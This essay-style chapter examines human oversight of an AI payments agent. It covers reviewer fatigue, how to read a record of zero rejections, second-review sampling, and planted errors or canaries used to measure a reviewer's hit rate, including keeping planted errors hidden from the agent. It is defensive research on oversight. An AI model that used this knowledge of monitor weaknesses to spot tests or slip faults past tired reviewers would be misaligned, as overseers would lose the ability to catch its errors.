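A company that doubts its reviewer's attention may be tempted to require approval for every payment. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated why this could backfire. The simulation uses 125 actions by a coding agent, which Turan labelled by hand as safe, needing approval or forbidden. Each action had a risk score from 0 to 100, which came from fixed rules in clear cases and from an AI model in ambiguous ones. Actions below a chosen score went ahead, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer who got tired according to this formula:

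r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far, C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring, and r(ℓ) is the chance that they catch a dangerous action at that point. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request. The chance then falls by two percentage points with each request, reaching 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th. It stays at 20% after that.

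Turan varied the risk score at which actions went to the reviewer and counted how many dangerous actions got through because the reviewer either never saw them or was too tired to catch them.

| Requests before tiring (C) | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
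| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, asking about every action let more danger through than asking about roughly two thirds of them. The failure rates are high partly because Turan deliberately chose many difficult actions and counted 83 of the 125 as dangerous.

The same formula gives a rough estimate for the payments company. Suppose C is 25 and the reviewer recovers fully overnight. The formula doesn't include recovery, so this is an added assumption. With 10 flagged payments a day, the reviewer never tires and catches every faulty payment that the monitor flags. If the reviewer had to approve all 200 payments each day, they would catch only 20% of faulty payments for most of the day and about 38% over the whole day, assuming the faulty payments were spread evenly.

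Whether the shorter queue is better therefore depends on the monitor. If it flags half of the faulty payments, the reviewer catches 50% with the short queue and 38% with the long one. If it flags only a quarter, reviewing everything is still better despite the fatigue. Turan's result requires both a tired reviewer and a monitor that is reasonably good at leaving out safe actions.

Turan states that the fatigue in the simulation is an assumption. No human reviewer took part, and the starting point, the rate of decline and the 20% floor are not fitted to data from real people. The simulation shows what follows if reviewers tire in this way, and Turan calls for a human study of whether they do.

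In a study Anthropic announced in August 2026, a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks with Claude Code. During each session, the firm replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

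The drop fits the idea that reviewers get worse as requests accumulate, but fatigue may not explain all of it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who click quickly without reading may be more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was announcing that an automated check would replace most of these prompts by default. That check blocked 89% of the same commands.

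The starting catch rate is a bigger problem for the simulation than the decline. Turan assumed that a fresh reviewer catches everything and noted that this was optimistic. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. For people like them, a shorter queue would prevent some of the decline but leave most of the misses. The payments company could cut its flags from 50 a week to 20, and a reviewer who never learned to compare account numbers with the contract could still approve a changed one first thing on Monday morning.

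## What a period without interventions proves

After four weeks, the payments reviewer has approved 200 flagged payments and rejected none. A manager could take this as evidence that the agent works well, while an auditor could suspect that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. Both rely on negative evidence, the absence of rejections, as auditors did when they took a customer's silence as agreement. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely an attentive reviewer would have been to reject at least one of the payments.

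### When silence counts as evidence

The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that the popular saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is literally false. He relies on the law of likelihood, the principle that an observation supports whichever of two hypotheses made it more probable. The ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the support.

In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) makes a similar argument with bear tracks. Tracks in the snow around a cabin are more likely if a bear has visited, so clean snow must be more likely if no bear has. If a visiting bear left tracks nine times in ten, clean snow would be ten times as likely without a bear as with one. If the ground were mostly rock and a bear left tracks only one time in ten, clean snow would be about 1.1 times as likely.

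The absence of a sign is therefore evidence that something didn't happen only to the extent that we would expect the sign if it had. Stephens adds that somebody has to look for the sign. A person who never leaves the cabin sees no tracks whether or not a bear came, so their report of no tracks isn't evidence that the bear stayed away.

Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a reply to Sober, points out that people can agree on which hypothesis an absence of evidence supports without agreeing on how strongly. Suppose an expedition looks for fossils of an animal halfway between two species and finds none. This is some evidence that the animal never existed. Its strength depends on the chance that such an animal would have left fossils where the expedition dug, and scientists may have very different views on that. They then can't say whether the animal probably never existed or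 the expedition didn't look hard enough. Strevens offers this as an interpretation of the saying but thinks it may go too far, since it implies that hardly any fruitless search counts as scientific evidence. The payments company can measure some of the probabilities that the fossil hunters have to guess.

### The chance of 200 approvals in a row

Let f be the fault rate among flagged payments and h the reviewer's hit rate. Suppose for now that the reviewer never rejects a good payment. A rejection then requires a payment to be faulty and the reviewer to catch it, which has probability fh. The payment goes through with probability 1 − fh. If the payments are independent of each other, the chance that all n of them go through is:

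(1 − fh)ⁿ

Vets use the same formula to judge whether a country's cattle are free of a disease. They choose a low infection rate and calculate the chance that testing would have found at least one case if the disease were that common (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*).

An attentive payments reviewer might catch 80% of faults. A disengaged one might catch 10%, close to the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused. The last column of the table assumes the company initially thought the two kinds of reviewer equally likely.

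| Fault rate | Chance of no rejections, attentive | Chance of no rejections, disengaged | Probability that the reviewer is disengaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0003 | 0.37 | over 99% |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.82 | 80% |
| 0.1% | 0.85 | 0.98 | 53% |

At a fault rate of 1%, the last column is 0.82 divided by the sum of 0.82 and 0.20, or 80%. If the company had initially put the chance of disengagement at 10%, it would rise to 31% rather than 80%. The count should also include only payments that the reviewer answered. The recoded log has 171 of these, which would lower the 80% to 77%.

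The same 200 approvals are thus strong evidence of disengagement if 5% of the flagged payments are faulty, and almost no evidence if 0.1% are. Interpreting a lack of interventions therefore requires an estimate of the fault rate from outside the log. The better the agent, the less a lack of interventions shows about the reviewer. At a fault rate of 1%, the reviewer should have seen about two faulty payments in four weeks, while at 0.1% it would take 40 weeks to see that many.

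If the company doesn't know the fault rate, it has to consider the agent and the reviewer together. Suppose it thinks fault rates of 1% and 0.1% are equally likely, and that the two kinds of reviewer are also equally likely.

| Combination | Before | After 200 approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive reviewer, 1% of payments faulty | 25% | 7% |
| Attentive reviewer, 0.1% faulty | 25% | 30% |
| Disengaged reviewer, 1% faulty | 25% | 29% |
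| Disengaged reviewer, 0.1% faulty | 25% | 34% |

The approvals are mainly evidence against an attentive reviewer overseeing the more error-prone agent. They give some support to both the manager and the auditor, since the probability that the agent is the better one rises from 50% to 64%, and the probability that the reviewer is disengaged rises from 50% to 63%.

This matters if the company wants to use the quiet period to justify less oversight. If the fault rate were 1.9%, an attentive reviewer would have only a 5% chance of giving 200 approvals in a row, so the company could be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. With a disengaged reviewer, it could be equally confident only that the rate is below about 15%.

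### Twenty-three months without polio

Polio surveillance in Nigeria has put this kind of reasoning to the test. Health services there look for polio by testing children with sudden paralysis and sampling wastewater. Neither method found wild poliovirus from August 2014 to June 2016.

Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, later calculated how much confidence those 23 months justified. They estimated that surveillance for paralysis and wastewater sampling together had a 5–9% chance each month of detecting the virus if it was still circulating at a low level, because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis and the wastewater sampling covered few people. At 7% a month, the chance of missing the virus in all 23 months is about 19%. If the odds that it had gone were even beforehand,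 23 months without a detection raise the probability to 84%. Their more detailed model gave 85%.

In July 2016 the virus reappeared in the north-eastern state of Borno, where it had probably been spreading undetected. This is consistent with the calculation, because an 85% probability of elimination leaves a 15% chance that the virus is still circulating. After four more years without a detection, the model's estimate rose to 98%, and Nigeria's elimination of the virus was officially certified.

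The usual measures of reporting quality were above target in most of Nigeria, but conflict had made parts of Borno hard to reach. The payments company could have a similar blind spot if its reviewer checked most invoices carefully but approved everything from one foreign subsidiary because the contracts were in a language they couldn't read.

Nightingale and colleagues knew both outcomes when they tested their model, which makes its success less impressive. Its results also depended heavily on the lowest level of infection the search had to be able to detect. When they set that level at one infection per 10,000 children instead of one per 100,000, the model gave high confidence that the virus was absent by mid-2015, while it was still circulating.

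### Mistaken rejections as a clue

An attentive reviewer sometimes stops a good payment, for instance because a supplier doesn't answer the phone. If g is the share of good payments that the reviewer rejects, the chance of no interventions becomes:

(1 − fh − (1 − f)g)ⁿ

Suppose the fault rate is 0.1% and attentive reviewers reject 2% of good payments. An attentive reviewer would then have only a 1.5% chance of approving all 200 payments, while a disengaged reviewer who never rejects a good payment would have a 98% chance. If we initially put the probability of disengagement at 50%, 200 straight approvals would raise it to more than 98%. Without the mistaken rejections, the same fault rate raised it to only 53%. When an agent rarely makes mistakes, the absence of mistaken rejections can therefore be stronger evidence of disengagement than the absence of caught faults.

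Medical tests work in a similar way. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* considers a tapeworm test that comes back positive for 4% of uninfected people. Among 500 uninfected people, health workers should expect about 20 positive results. If they got none, they would have reason to wonder whether the test was working.

The strength of this clue depends on the estimate of how often attentive reviewers reject good payments. If the rate is 0.2% instead of 2%, the probability of disengagement is 63%. Careful reviewers may also resolve their doubts before they reject anything. Meletis and colleagues explain that vets usually assume there are no false positives because they investigate every positive result until they confirm or dismiss it. A payments reviewer who calls the supplier about each doubtful payment might likewise never reject a good one.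 The company should therefore look for those calls before treating a lack of mistakes as suspicious.

### Lenient or inattentive?

Vigilance researchers take the distinction between losing sensitivity and wanting stronger evidence from signal detection theory. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs.

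In the theory's simplest version, each payment looks suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. Faulty payments look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap because some valid payments look odd and some faulty ones look ordinary. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The threshold is how suspicious a payment must look before the reviewer rejects it.

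The reviewers in this table all have a sensitivity of 2.5 for the payments they read, if they read any.

| Reviewer | Faulty payments rejected | Good payments rejected | Mistaken rejections expected in 200 good payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, moderate threshold | 80% | 5% | 10 |
| Reads everything, very high threshold | 10% | under 0.01% | almost none |
| Reads one payment in eight, moderate threshold | 10% | 0.6% | 1 |
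| Reads nothing | 0% | 0% | none |

The lenient reviewer, who reads every payment but has a very high threshold for rejecting one, catches the same share of faults as the inattentive reviewer, who reads one payment in eight. The lenient reviewer needs clearer rules about when to reject a payment, while the inattentive one may need breaks or less work.

After a record of 200 approvals, it is very unlikely that the reviewer reads everything and has a moderate threshold, but the record doesn't show whether the reviewer is lenient or reads nothing. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, suggest that researchers who lack false alarms change the task so that people respond more readily. The payments company could do something similar without stopping any payments, by asking the reviewer to score how suspicious each flagged payment looks from 0 to 10. A lenient reviewer would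 tend to give riskier payments higher scores even when approving them, while someone who reads nothing could only guess.

The threshold may also depend on the software. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares two kinds of AI decision support and finds that people can perform equally well overall with both, yet weigh evidence differently and make different errors. Expertise did not protect people from this effect. The right response to a lenient record might therefore be to change the approval screen rather than the reviewer.

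### Where the formula can mislead

The formula treats the 200 payments as 200 separate chances to find a fault, but an agent's faults often come in batches. An agent that misreads one supplier's contract may send 20 payments to the wrong account. Suppose 1% of flagged payments are faulty on average, but the faults arrive in batches of 20, about once every 40 weeks. About 90% of four-week periods would then contain no faults. Both kinds of reviewer would usually have nothing to reject, so a period without rejections would leave the probability of disengagement at about 50% instead of raising it to 80%.

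The reviewer can also miss the same kind of fault every time. Someone who catches 80% of faults on average might catch every duplicate invoice but never notice a changed account number. Even 10,000 approvals would then be no evidence that the account numbers were right.

Changes in a reviewer's attention matter less than one might expect, unless they coincide with changes in the fault rate. If the reviewer catches 80% of faults in the morning and 10% in the afternoon, the chance of no rejections at a fault rate of 1% is about 41%, the same as for a reviewer who catches 45% all day. But if all the faults arrive in the afternoon, the chance rises to 82%, the same as for a reviewer who is disengaged all day.

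Besides complacency, the hit rate may fall as the agent improves because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment cited by *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching for targets missed 7% of them when half the trials contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rarer, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their sensitivity did not change consistently. A hit rate of 80% in a training exercise where half the payments were faulty could therefore be much higher than the hit rate in real work.

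These experiments may exaggerate the problem for payments. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which can be a sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. The shift was also larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, and payments reviewers rarely get such feedback. A higher threshold also may not explain misses on a live feed. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people watching a continuous display missed more targets when targets were rare, but their false alarms did not change.

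### Why a target intervention rate is a poor remedy

A company worried by 200 approvals might require each reviewer to reject at least 2% of flagged payments, or an average of one a week. At a fault rate of 0.1%, a reviewer would see one faulty payment every 20 weeks but would have to reject at least 20 payments in that time, so at least 19 of the rejections would be mistakes.

A disengaged reviewer could meet the target by rejecting four payments at random, which would catch only 2% of the faults. The log would contain four rejections whether or not the reviewer was paying attention, so the company would lose whatever evidence the number of rejections used to provide.

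The strongest argument for a target is that it could make a lenient reviewer stricter. If the lenient reviewer in the table lowered their threshold until they rejected 2% of good payments, their hit rate would rise from 10% to about 67%. That could justify four unnecessary delays every four weeks. But the company could achieve much of this improvement with a rule to reject any changed account that the supplier hasn't confirmed by phone. Unlike a target, this rule wouldn't force the reviewer to reject anything when all the accounts were in order.

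Experiments on visual search also suggest that pressure to find more targets increases false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked mixed in short periods with frequent targets and feedback, and it also increased false alarms. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram-reading task in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report one. None of these experiments tested a quota, but a quota also puts pressure on people to report more.

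More interventions do not necessarily mean better oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* notes that people who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, override accurate or fair outputs. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), defines effective oversight by its tangible, positive impact on outcomes, such as preventing harm. A reviewer who rejects a correct invoice to meet a quota has no such impact and delays the supplier's payment.

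The company could instead remove any pressure to approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system not harm people's careers where an employer measures how much work they get through. Not counting rejected payments against the reviewer would remove a reason to approve doubtful ones without creating a reason to reject good ones.

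## Checking silence with second reviews and planted errors

The payments company still can't tell from its log how many of the agent's payments are faulty, or how many of those faults its reviewer catches. It can estimate the number of faulty payments with a second review, in which someone else independently re-examines a sample of the payments that the reviewer let pass. To estimate how many faults the reviewer catches, it will probably need planted errors, which are faults it inserts on purpose.

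### Sampling the discard pile

Lawyers face a similar problem when a lawsuit requires a company to hand over its relevant documents. A company with a million emails uses search terms or AI to pick out those likely to be relevant, and nobody reads most of the rest. The other side then wants to know how many relevant emails the search missed.

An elusion test estimates this number. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of electronic evidence specialists, describes the test as a random sample of all the documents that the company does not plan to hand over or have anyone read. The share of relevant documents in the sample approximates the share among all those documents.

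In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a 2023 patent case, the parties disputed whether the plaintiff had handed over all its relevant emails. They agreed to an order requiring the plaintiff to redo part of the work and run an elusion test. According to the law firm Sidley, the discard pile in such a test includes the documents that matched no search term and those that a person read and judged irrelevant. The payments company's equivalent would be the 3,800 unflagged payments plus the 200 that the reviewer approved.

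Suppose a company hands over 8,100 emails and discards 90,000. Its lawyers read 1,500 of the discarded emails and find 15 relevant ones, or 1%, which suggests that the discarded pile contains about 900. If all 8,100 emails it handed over are relevant, the company found 8,100 of about 9,000 relevant emails, or 90%. Lawyers call this share recall, and it corresponds to an overseer's hit rate. But if the company had found only 100 relevant emails, the same 1% would mean that it had found 100 of about 1,000, or 10%, so a very poor search can still leave a low share of relevant emails in the discarded pile.

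ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discard pile can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked as relevant. If only 5,400 of the 8,100 emails were relevant, recall would be 86% rather than 90%. For the same reason, the payments company should have someone recheck any rejected payments, or it will count mistaken rejections as catches.

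No particular level of recall is legally sufficient. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, cite a case against Uber in which the court required the parties to disclose their recall but declined to set a minimum. They recommend defining a complete search before starting it. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells document-review software, but the advice is sound. A company that sees its test results before setting a standard can easily choose one that the results meet.

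### Just below the alert threshold

Banks investigate transactions that almost raised an alert to check whether their software is missing suspicious ones. If the software flags transfers above $10,000, analysts might look at some between $8,000 and $10,000. If many of these turn out to be suspicious, the threshold is too high. HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), from Hong Kong's banking regulator, lists this among the methods that banks commonly use to set their thresholds.

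FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes a bank that ran such tests and ignored the results. U.S. Bank had capped the number of alerts that its software could generate, and from 2007 it tested samples of transactions that fell just below the alert thresholds. In November 2011, its staff concluded that about half of the transactions reviewed in these tests over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012 and kept the caps, which allowed it to employ fewer investigators. It had about 30 at the time, for more than $340 billion in assets.

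When the bank later re-examined part of the period, it filed 1,528 late reports because of the suppressed alerts. FinCEN fined the bank $185 million for this and other failures and fined its former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

The bank had sampled the transactions closest to its limits, where suspicious ones were probably more common, so the figure of one half does not apply to everything it left unexamined. Sampling near the limits is an efficient way to find out whether a threshold should move, but estimating the total number of missed cases takes a random sample of all the unexamined transactions. The payments company could do both by checking 20 payments that its monitor almost flagged and a larger number chosen at random.

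One bank in the HKMA report has an arrangement even closer to the company's. It uses a machine-learning model to score alerts, closes the low-risk ones automatically and has staff check a sample. It also keeps a running estimate of the percentage of alerts that the model closed wrongly.

### What 300 clean payments show

Suppose a second reviewer picks 300 of the 3,800 unflagged payments at random, compares each with the contract and the purchase order, and finds nothing wrong. If a share f of the payments were faulty, the chance of this result would be about:

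(1 − f)³⁰⁰

If 1% of the payments were faulty, the chance of finding no faults in a sample of 300 would be 4.9%. The chance is lower at higher fault rates, so the company can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the payments are faulty, or about 38 of the 3,800. The exact limit is 36, because the sample is a noticeable part of the total. For any sample with no faults, dividing 3 by the number of items checked gives a quick approximation of the highest fault rate at this confidence level.

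Tighter limits take much more reviewing time. To rule out even four faulty payments, the second reviewer would have to check about 2,000 of the 3,800. If each check takes eight minutes, 300 checks already take 40 hours. The company could sample large payments more heavily, since one wrong payment of €50,000 costs more than 100 wrong payments of €300. It would then need to estimate the fault rates for large and small payments separately before combining them.

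About 71 of the 300 would probably come from the 900 payments that went out while the reviewer was away or the feed was down. A fault in one of these would count against the agent and the monitor but wouldn't be evidence about the reviewer's attention, so the company should report these payments separately.

### From missed faults to a hit rate

A second review can also help estimate the hit rate if the first reviewer has stopped some faulty payments. Suppose that in a different month the first reviewer rejects 12 flagged payments, all of them faulty, and approves the other 188. A second reviewer checks a random half of the 188 and finds three faulty ones, which suggests about six in total. The first reviewer therefore caught an estimated 12 of 18 faulty payments, a hit rate of 67%. With so few faults, the true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 80%.

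The calculation gives no useful result for the four weeks in which the reviewer rejected nothing. If a second review of the 200 approvals finds one faulty payment, the reviewer's hit rate is zero out of one. If it finds none, the hit rate is undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

### When both reviewers miss the same thing

These calculations assume that the second reviewer catches every fault in the sample. If the second reviewer catches only half, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with a fault rate of about 2%, or 76 payments.

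The estimated hit rate is less accurate if both reviewers miss the same kinds of fault. Suppose the agent prepares 40 faulty payments, of which 20 are duplicate invoices and 20 go to account numbers that a fraudster has changed. The first reviewer stops all the duplicates but none of the payments to changed account numbers. The second reviewer learned the job from the first, so they also look only for duplicates and find no more faults. The company would calculate a hit rate of 100%, when the true figure is 50%. Checking more payments wouldn't help, because the second reviewer would miss the changed account numbers in those too.

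The second reviewer therefore needs to use a different method from the first. They could start from the supplier's statement of payments received, which would reveal a payment to the wrong account even if they never looked at account numbers. They should also not see the first reviewer's notes until they have reached their own conclusion, since a note such as "new account confirmed by phone" could persuade them to look no further.

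U.S. Bank's checks of its monitoring software had a similar weakness. According to FinCEN, a regulator told the bank in 2010 that the person validating the software was not independent, because that person was mainly responsible for running it. In the following years, the employee who managed the software wrote the validation and asked a colleague to review it. The United Arab Emirates central bank's *Post-Implementation Testing, Tuning, and Validation* calls for validators who have expertise and are independent of the software's development. A small company may struggle to find one person with both. Its outside accountant might be the best candidate, at least for a few days each quarter.

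### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airports have planted errors for decades, on a much larger scale than anyone has tried with AI agents. The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

The airport version is called threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how it worked at one European airport in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The system had libraries of about 1,000 X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items, each shown from four angles. The software added one of these images, at a random position, to the X-rays of 2.9% of passengers' bags. A security officer who suspected a prohibited item pressed a button, and the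 system immediately showed whether the item was fictional. If it was, the officer had to inspect the bag again without the added image, and if it wasn't, colleagues searched the bag. The software recorded every planted image as found or missed.

Officers know the system monitors them. EU rules require additional training for those whose hit rate falls below a set level, and some airports use the results to reward or penalize officers.

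Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers over four years and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers found the item in 79% of these tests. Officers whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Results on planted images therefore help identify which officers are better at finding real items. However, officers found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a company shouldn't assume that a reviewer who catches 90% of planted errors also catches 90% of real ones.

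The study did not compare officers who see planted images with officers who don't, so it can't show how much the practice improves detection. It better supports using the images to tell good officers from weaker ones, but this takes many images. About 100 per officer were enough for a rough comparison in most of the early periods. If the results have consequences for the individual, such as compulsory training, the paper recommends a higher standard of reliability, which took 214 images on average. The number needed rose over the four years as officers' scores bunched together near the top. The officers may have improved or just come to recognise the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year.

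Some planted images also look fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 officers examine images from a European airport. In about one image in six, the threat was oddly aligned with the objects around it, like a bomb lying at an angle in a tray where everything else is straight. This made the threat easier to spot, but the effect was small. Without these flaws, the airport's miss rate would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Leaving out bags with little in them had a much larger effect, lowering the detection rate by about 10 percentage points, and a terrorist would presumably choose a full bag.

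The payments company could make the same mistake by planting a €90,000 invoice from an unknown supplier. A fraudster would more likely copy a real invoice and change four digits of the account number.

### How many planted errors are enough?

If the reviewer catches every planted error, the company can calculate the lowest plausible hit rate. A reviewer with hit rate h catches all n errors with probability hⁿ. For 20 errors, this probability is about 5% when h is 86%, so catching all 20 supports a hit rate of at least 86% with 95% confidence. Showing a hit rate of at least 95% with the same confidence takes 59 catches out of 59.

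| Planted errors | Lowest plausible hit rate if the reviewer catches all | If the reviewer misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 29 | 90% | 85% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |

One miss is expensive. A reviewer who misses one error would need to catch 92 out of 93 to support the same 95%.

Once the company has measured the reviewer's hit rate, it can use the formula for a run of approvals. If the reviewer catches at least 86% of faults, the 171 payments they actually answered and approved suggest that no more than about 2% of flagged payments are faulty.

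A reviewer could catch all 59 planted errors by rejecting everything, so the company also has to count how many good payments the reviewer rejects. Buser and colleagues could not do this, because officers also reject bags for harmless reasons such as a large bottle of shampoo. The payments company can do it more easily by including ordinary payments that the second reviewer has already confirmed as correct.

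The results also apply only to the kinds of error the company thought to plant. If 54 of the 59 planted errors are duplicate invoices and five are changed account numbers, a reviewer who catches every duplicate but misses all five changed numbers still scores 92%. The company should report each kind separately, even though the separate figures will be less precise. Second reviews can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, and the company can then include them in later tests.

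### Why common faults are easier to catch

Adding 59 planted errors to the 200 flagged payments could also make the reviewer look better than they are. About 23% of the payments they saw would be planted errors, while the real fault rate might be 1% or less, and people are more likely to miss rare targets (the prevalence effect).

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published the original experiment on this effect in 2005. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, challenged the effect's importance. They found that people who rarely see a target habitually answer quickly, and often realise their mistake just after pressing the wrong key. When participants could correct their last answer, they missed far fewer targets. A payments system could easily do the same by holding each approved payment for a minute and letting the reviewer withdraw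 the approval.

Radiologists also missed more cancers when cancers were rare, though, and hasty key presses can't easily explain that. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports on a study that inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. If the payments reviewer were affected to the same degree, a test full of planted errors would suggest that the reviewer catches 88% of errors when the real figure is 70%.

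The rarity of each kind of target matters too. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, used data from millions of searches in a game where players look for illegal items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players were not professionals, but the result suggests planting many duplicate invoices would do little to keep a reviewer alert to a rarer fraud.

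Rarity may sometimes make people stricter. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts the usual effect, in which people become more lenient, with one in which they broaden their idea of what counts as a target as clear examples become rarer. It also examines the role of feedback. A payments reviewer who hasn't seen a fraud for months might therefore start rejecting invoices that are merely untidy. There is no sign of this in the 200 approvals, but the possibility is another reason to count mistaken rejections.

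The company can keep its test realistic by planting errors slowly. At the airport's rate of about 3%, it would plant six among every 200 flagged payments. Planting 59 errors would then take about 39 weeks, and planting 20 would take about 13. By then, the agent and the reviewer may have changed. A sensible compromise might be to plant six a month, accept a rough answer after the first quarter and continue planting.

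If the real fault rate were 0.1%, the reviewer would see faults about 30 times as often as before with even six planted errors a month. Planting errors may make the reviewer more alert, which is one reason airports do it. But the measured hit rate would then apply only while the company kept planting errors.

### Test environments or live work?

The guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, restricts the "forced error" mode, which plants errors for human reviewers to catch, to test environments because using it in live operation could lead to a real error. In one of the guide's examples, an AI system for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. If the doctor missed the error in live operation, a patient might receive the unsuitable dose. Deployers would use the mode before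 the system goes live and as a training exercise.

The main weakness of a separate test is that people know they are being tested. They expect errors, have no real work waiting, and face no consequences if they are wrong. These conditions can raise or lower their performance. The radiologists did better in the session full of cancers than in their normal work, while the low stakes may have made people less careful in the coding experiment and in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands.

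Airports can plant threats in live screening because the threats exist only on the screen. An officer who misses a fictional bomb lets through a harmless bag. The mammogram study used a hospital's live workflow in much the same way. Errors can therefore be planted in live work if missing one has no consequences. Planted errors would be unsafe in an insulin system that sends the approved dose straight to the pump, but a payments system can use them if its software blocks planted payments whatever the reviewer clicks.

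AESIA's caution is still reasonable as a default, because the block could fail. If a company plants 72 errors a year and its block fails once in 1,000 times, it has about a 7% chance of sending at least one of them that year. This risk is trivial if the error is a €300 payment to the company's own account, but far too high if it is an insulin dose.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in the output of AI agents, both in and outside test environments. They call these errors canaries and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They point out that the method doesn't depend on the overseer's judgement in the moment, so it keeps working when that judgement gets worse. They have not tested the proposal on people overseeing agents.

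### Safeguards for live use with an agent

The most important safeguard is to keep the planted error away from the agent. If the company changed an account number in the supplier database, the agent might use it in later payments or try to correct it, so the company should change only what appears on the approval screen. The payment system should check payments against a list of planted items that the agent can't read or edit. The planted account should belong to the company so that the money isn't lost if this check fails.

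A planted error can also have effects outside the software. A conscientious reviewer who sees a changed account number will phone the supplier, who will be alarmed by a change they never requested. To prevent this, the company could invent a supplier and have a colleague answer its phone, or reveal the test as soon as the reviewer starts to dial. If the reviewer presses the stop button on the live feed, all the agent's real payments may stop too, so someone must be ready to restart them.

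The system should reveal each planted error right after the reviewer decides, whether or not they caught it. If the company made the error by altering a real payment, the original payment should then go back into the queue for review, so that a supplier doesn't go unpaid because of a test.

Feedback on planted errors can also lead reviewers to dismiss real ones. Buser and colleagues warn that airport security officers who encounter threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no planted image. A payments reviewer could similarly reject a payment, learn that it wasn't a test and conclude that it is fine. The feedback should therefore state that the payment is real and needs investigating. Airports also run covert tests with real objects, partly to keep officers expecting real threats.

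Planted errors need their own code in the log. Without one, the company would count them as the agent's faults, and a manager comparing months might think the agent had become worse. Developers who train agents on people's approvals should also leave planted errors out of the training data, or an agent could learn from a mistaken approval.

The reviewer should know that the company plants errors and what happens after a miss, but not when the errors will appear. A single miss doesn't show that a reviewer's judgement has degraded, because someone with a steady hit rate of 90% has an 88% chance of missing at least one error in 20. Mitchell and colleagues therefore go too far in describing a missed planted error as direct evidence of degraded judgement. Offering a break after one miss does little harm even if the reviewer was just unlucky, but the company should wait for a longer record before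 deciding that someone is bad at the job.

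## What a duty to justify inaction does

Writing a reason for each of the 200 flagged payments would take the payments reviewer about seven hours every four weeks. That time might be well spent if people who know they will have to explain a decision look more carefully before making it.

### Does having to explain a decision make people more careful?

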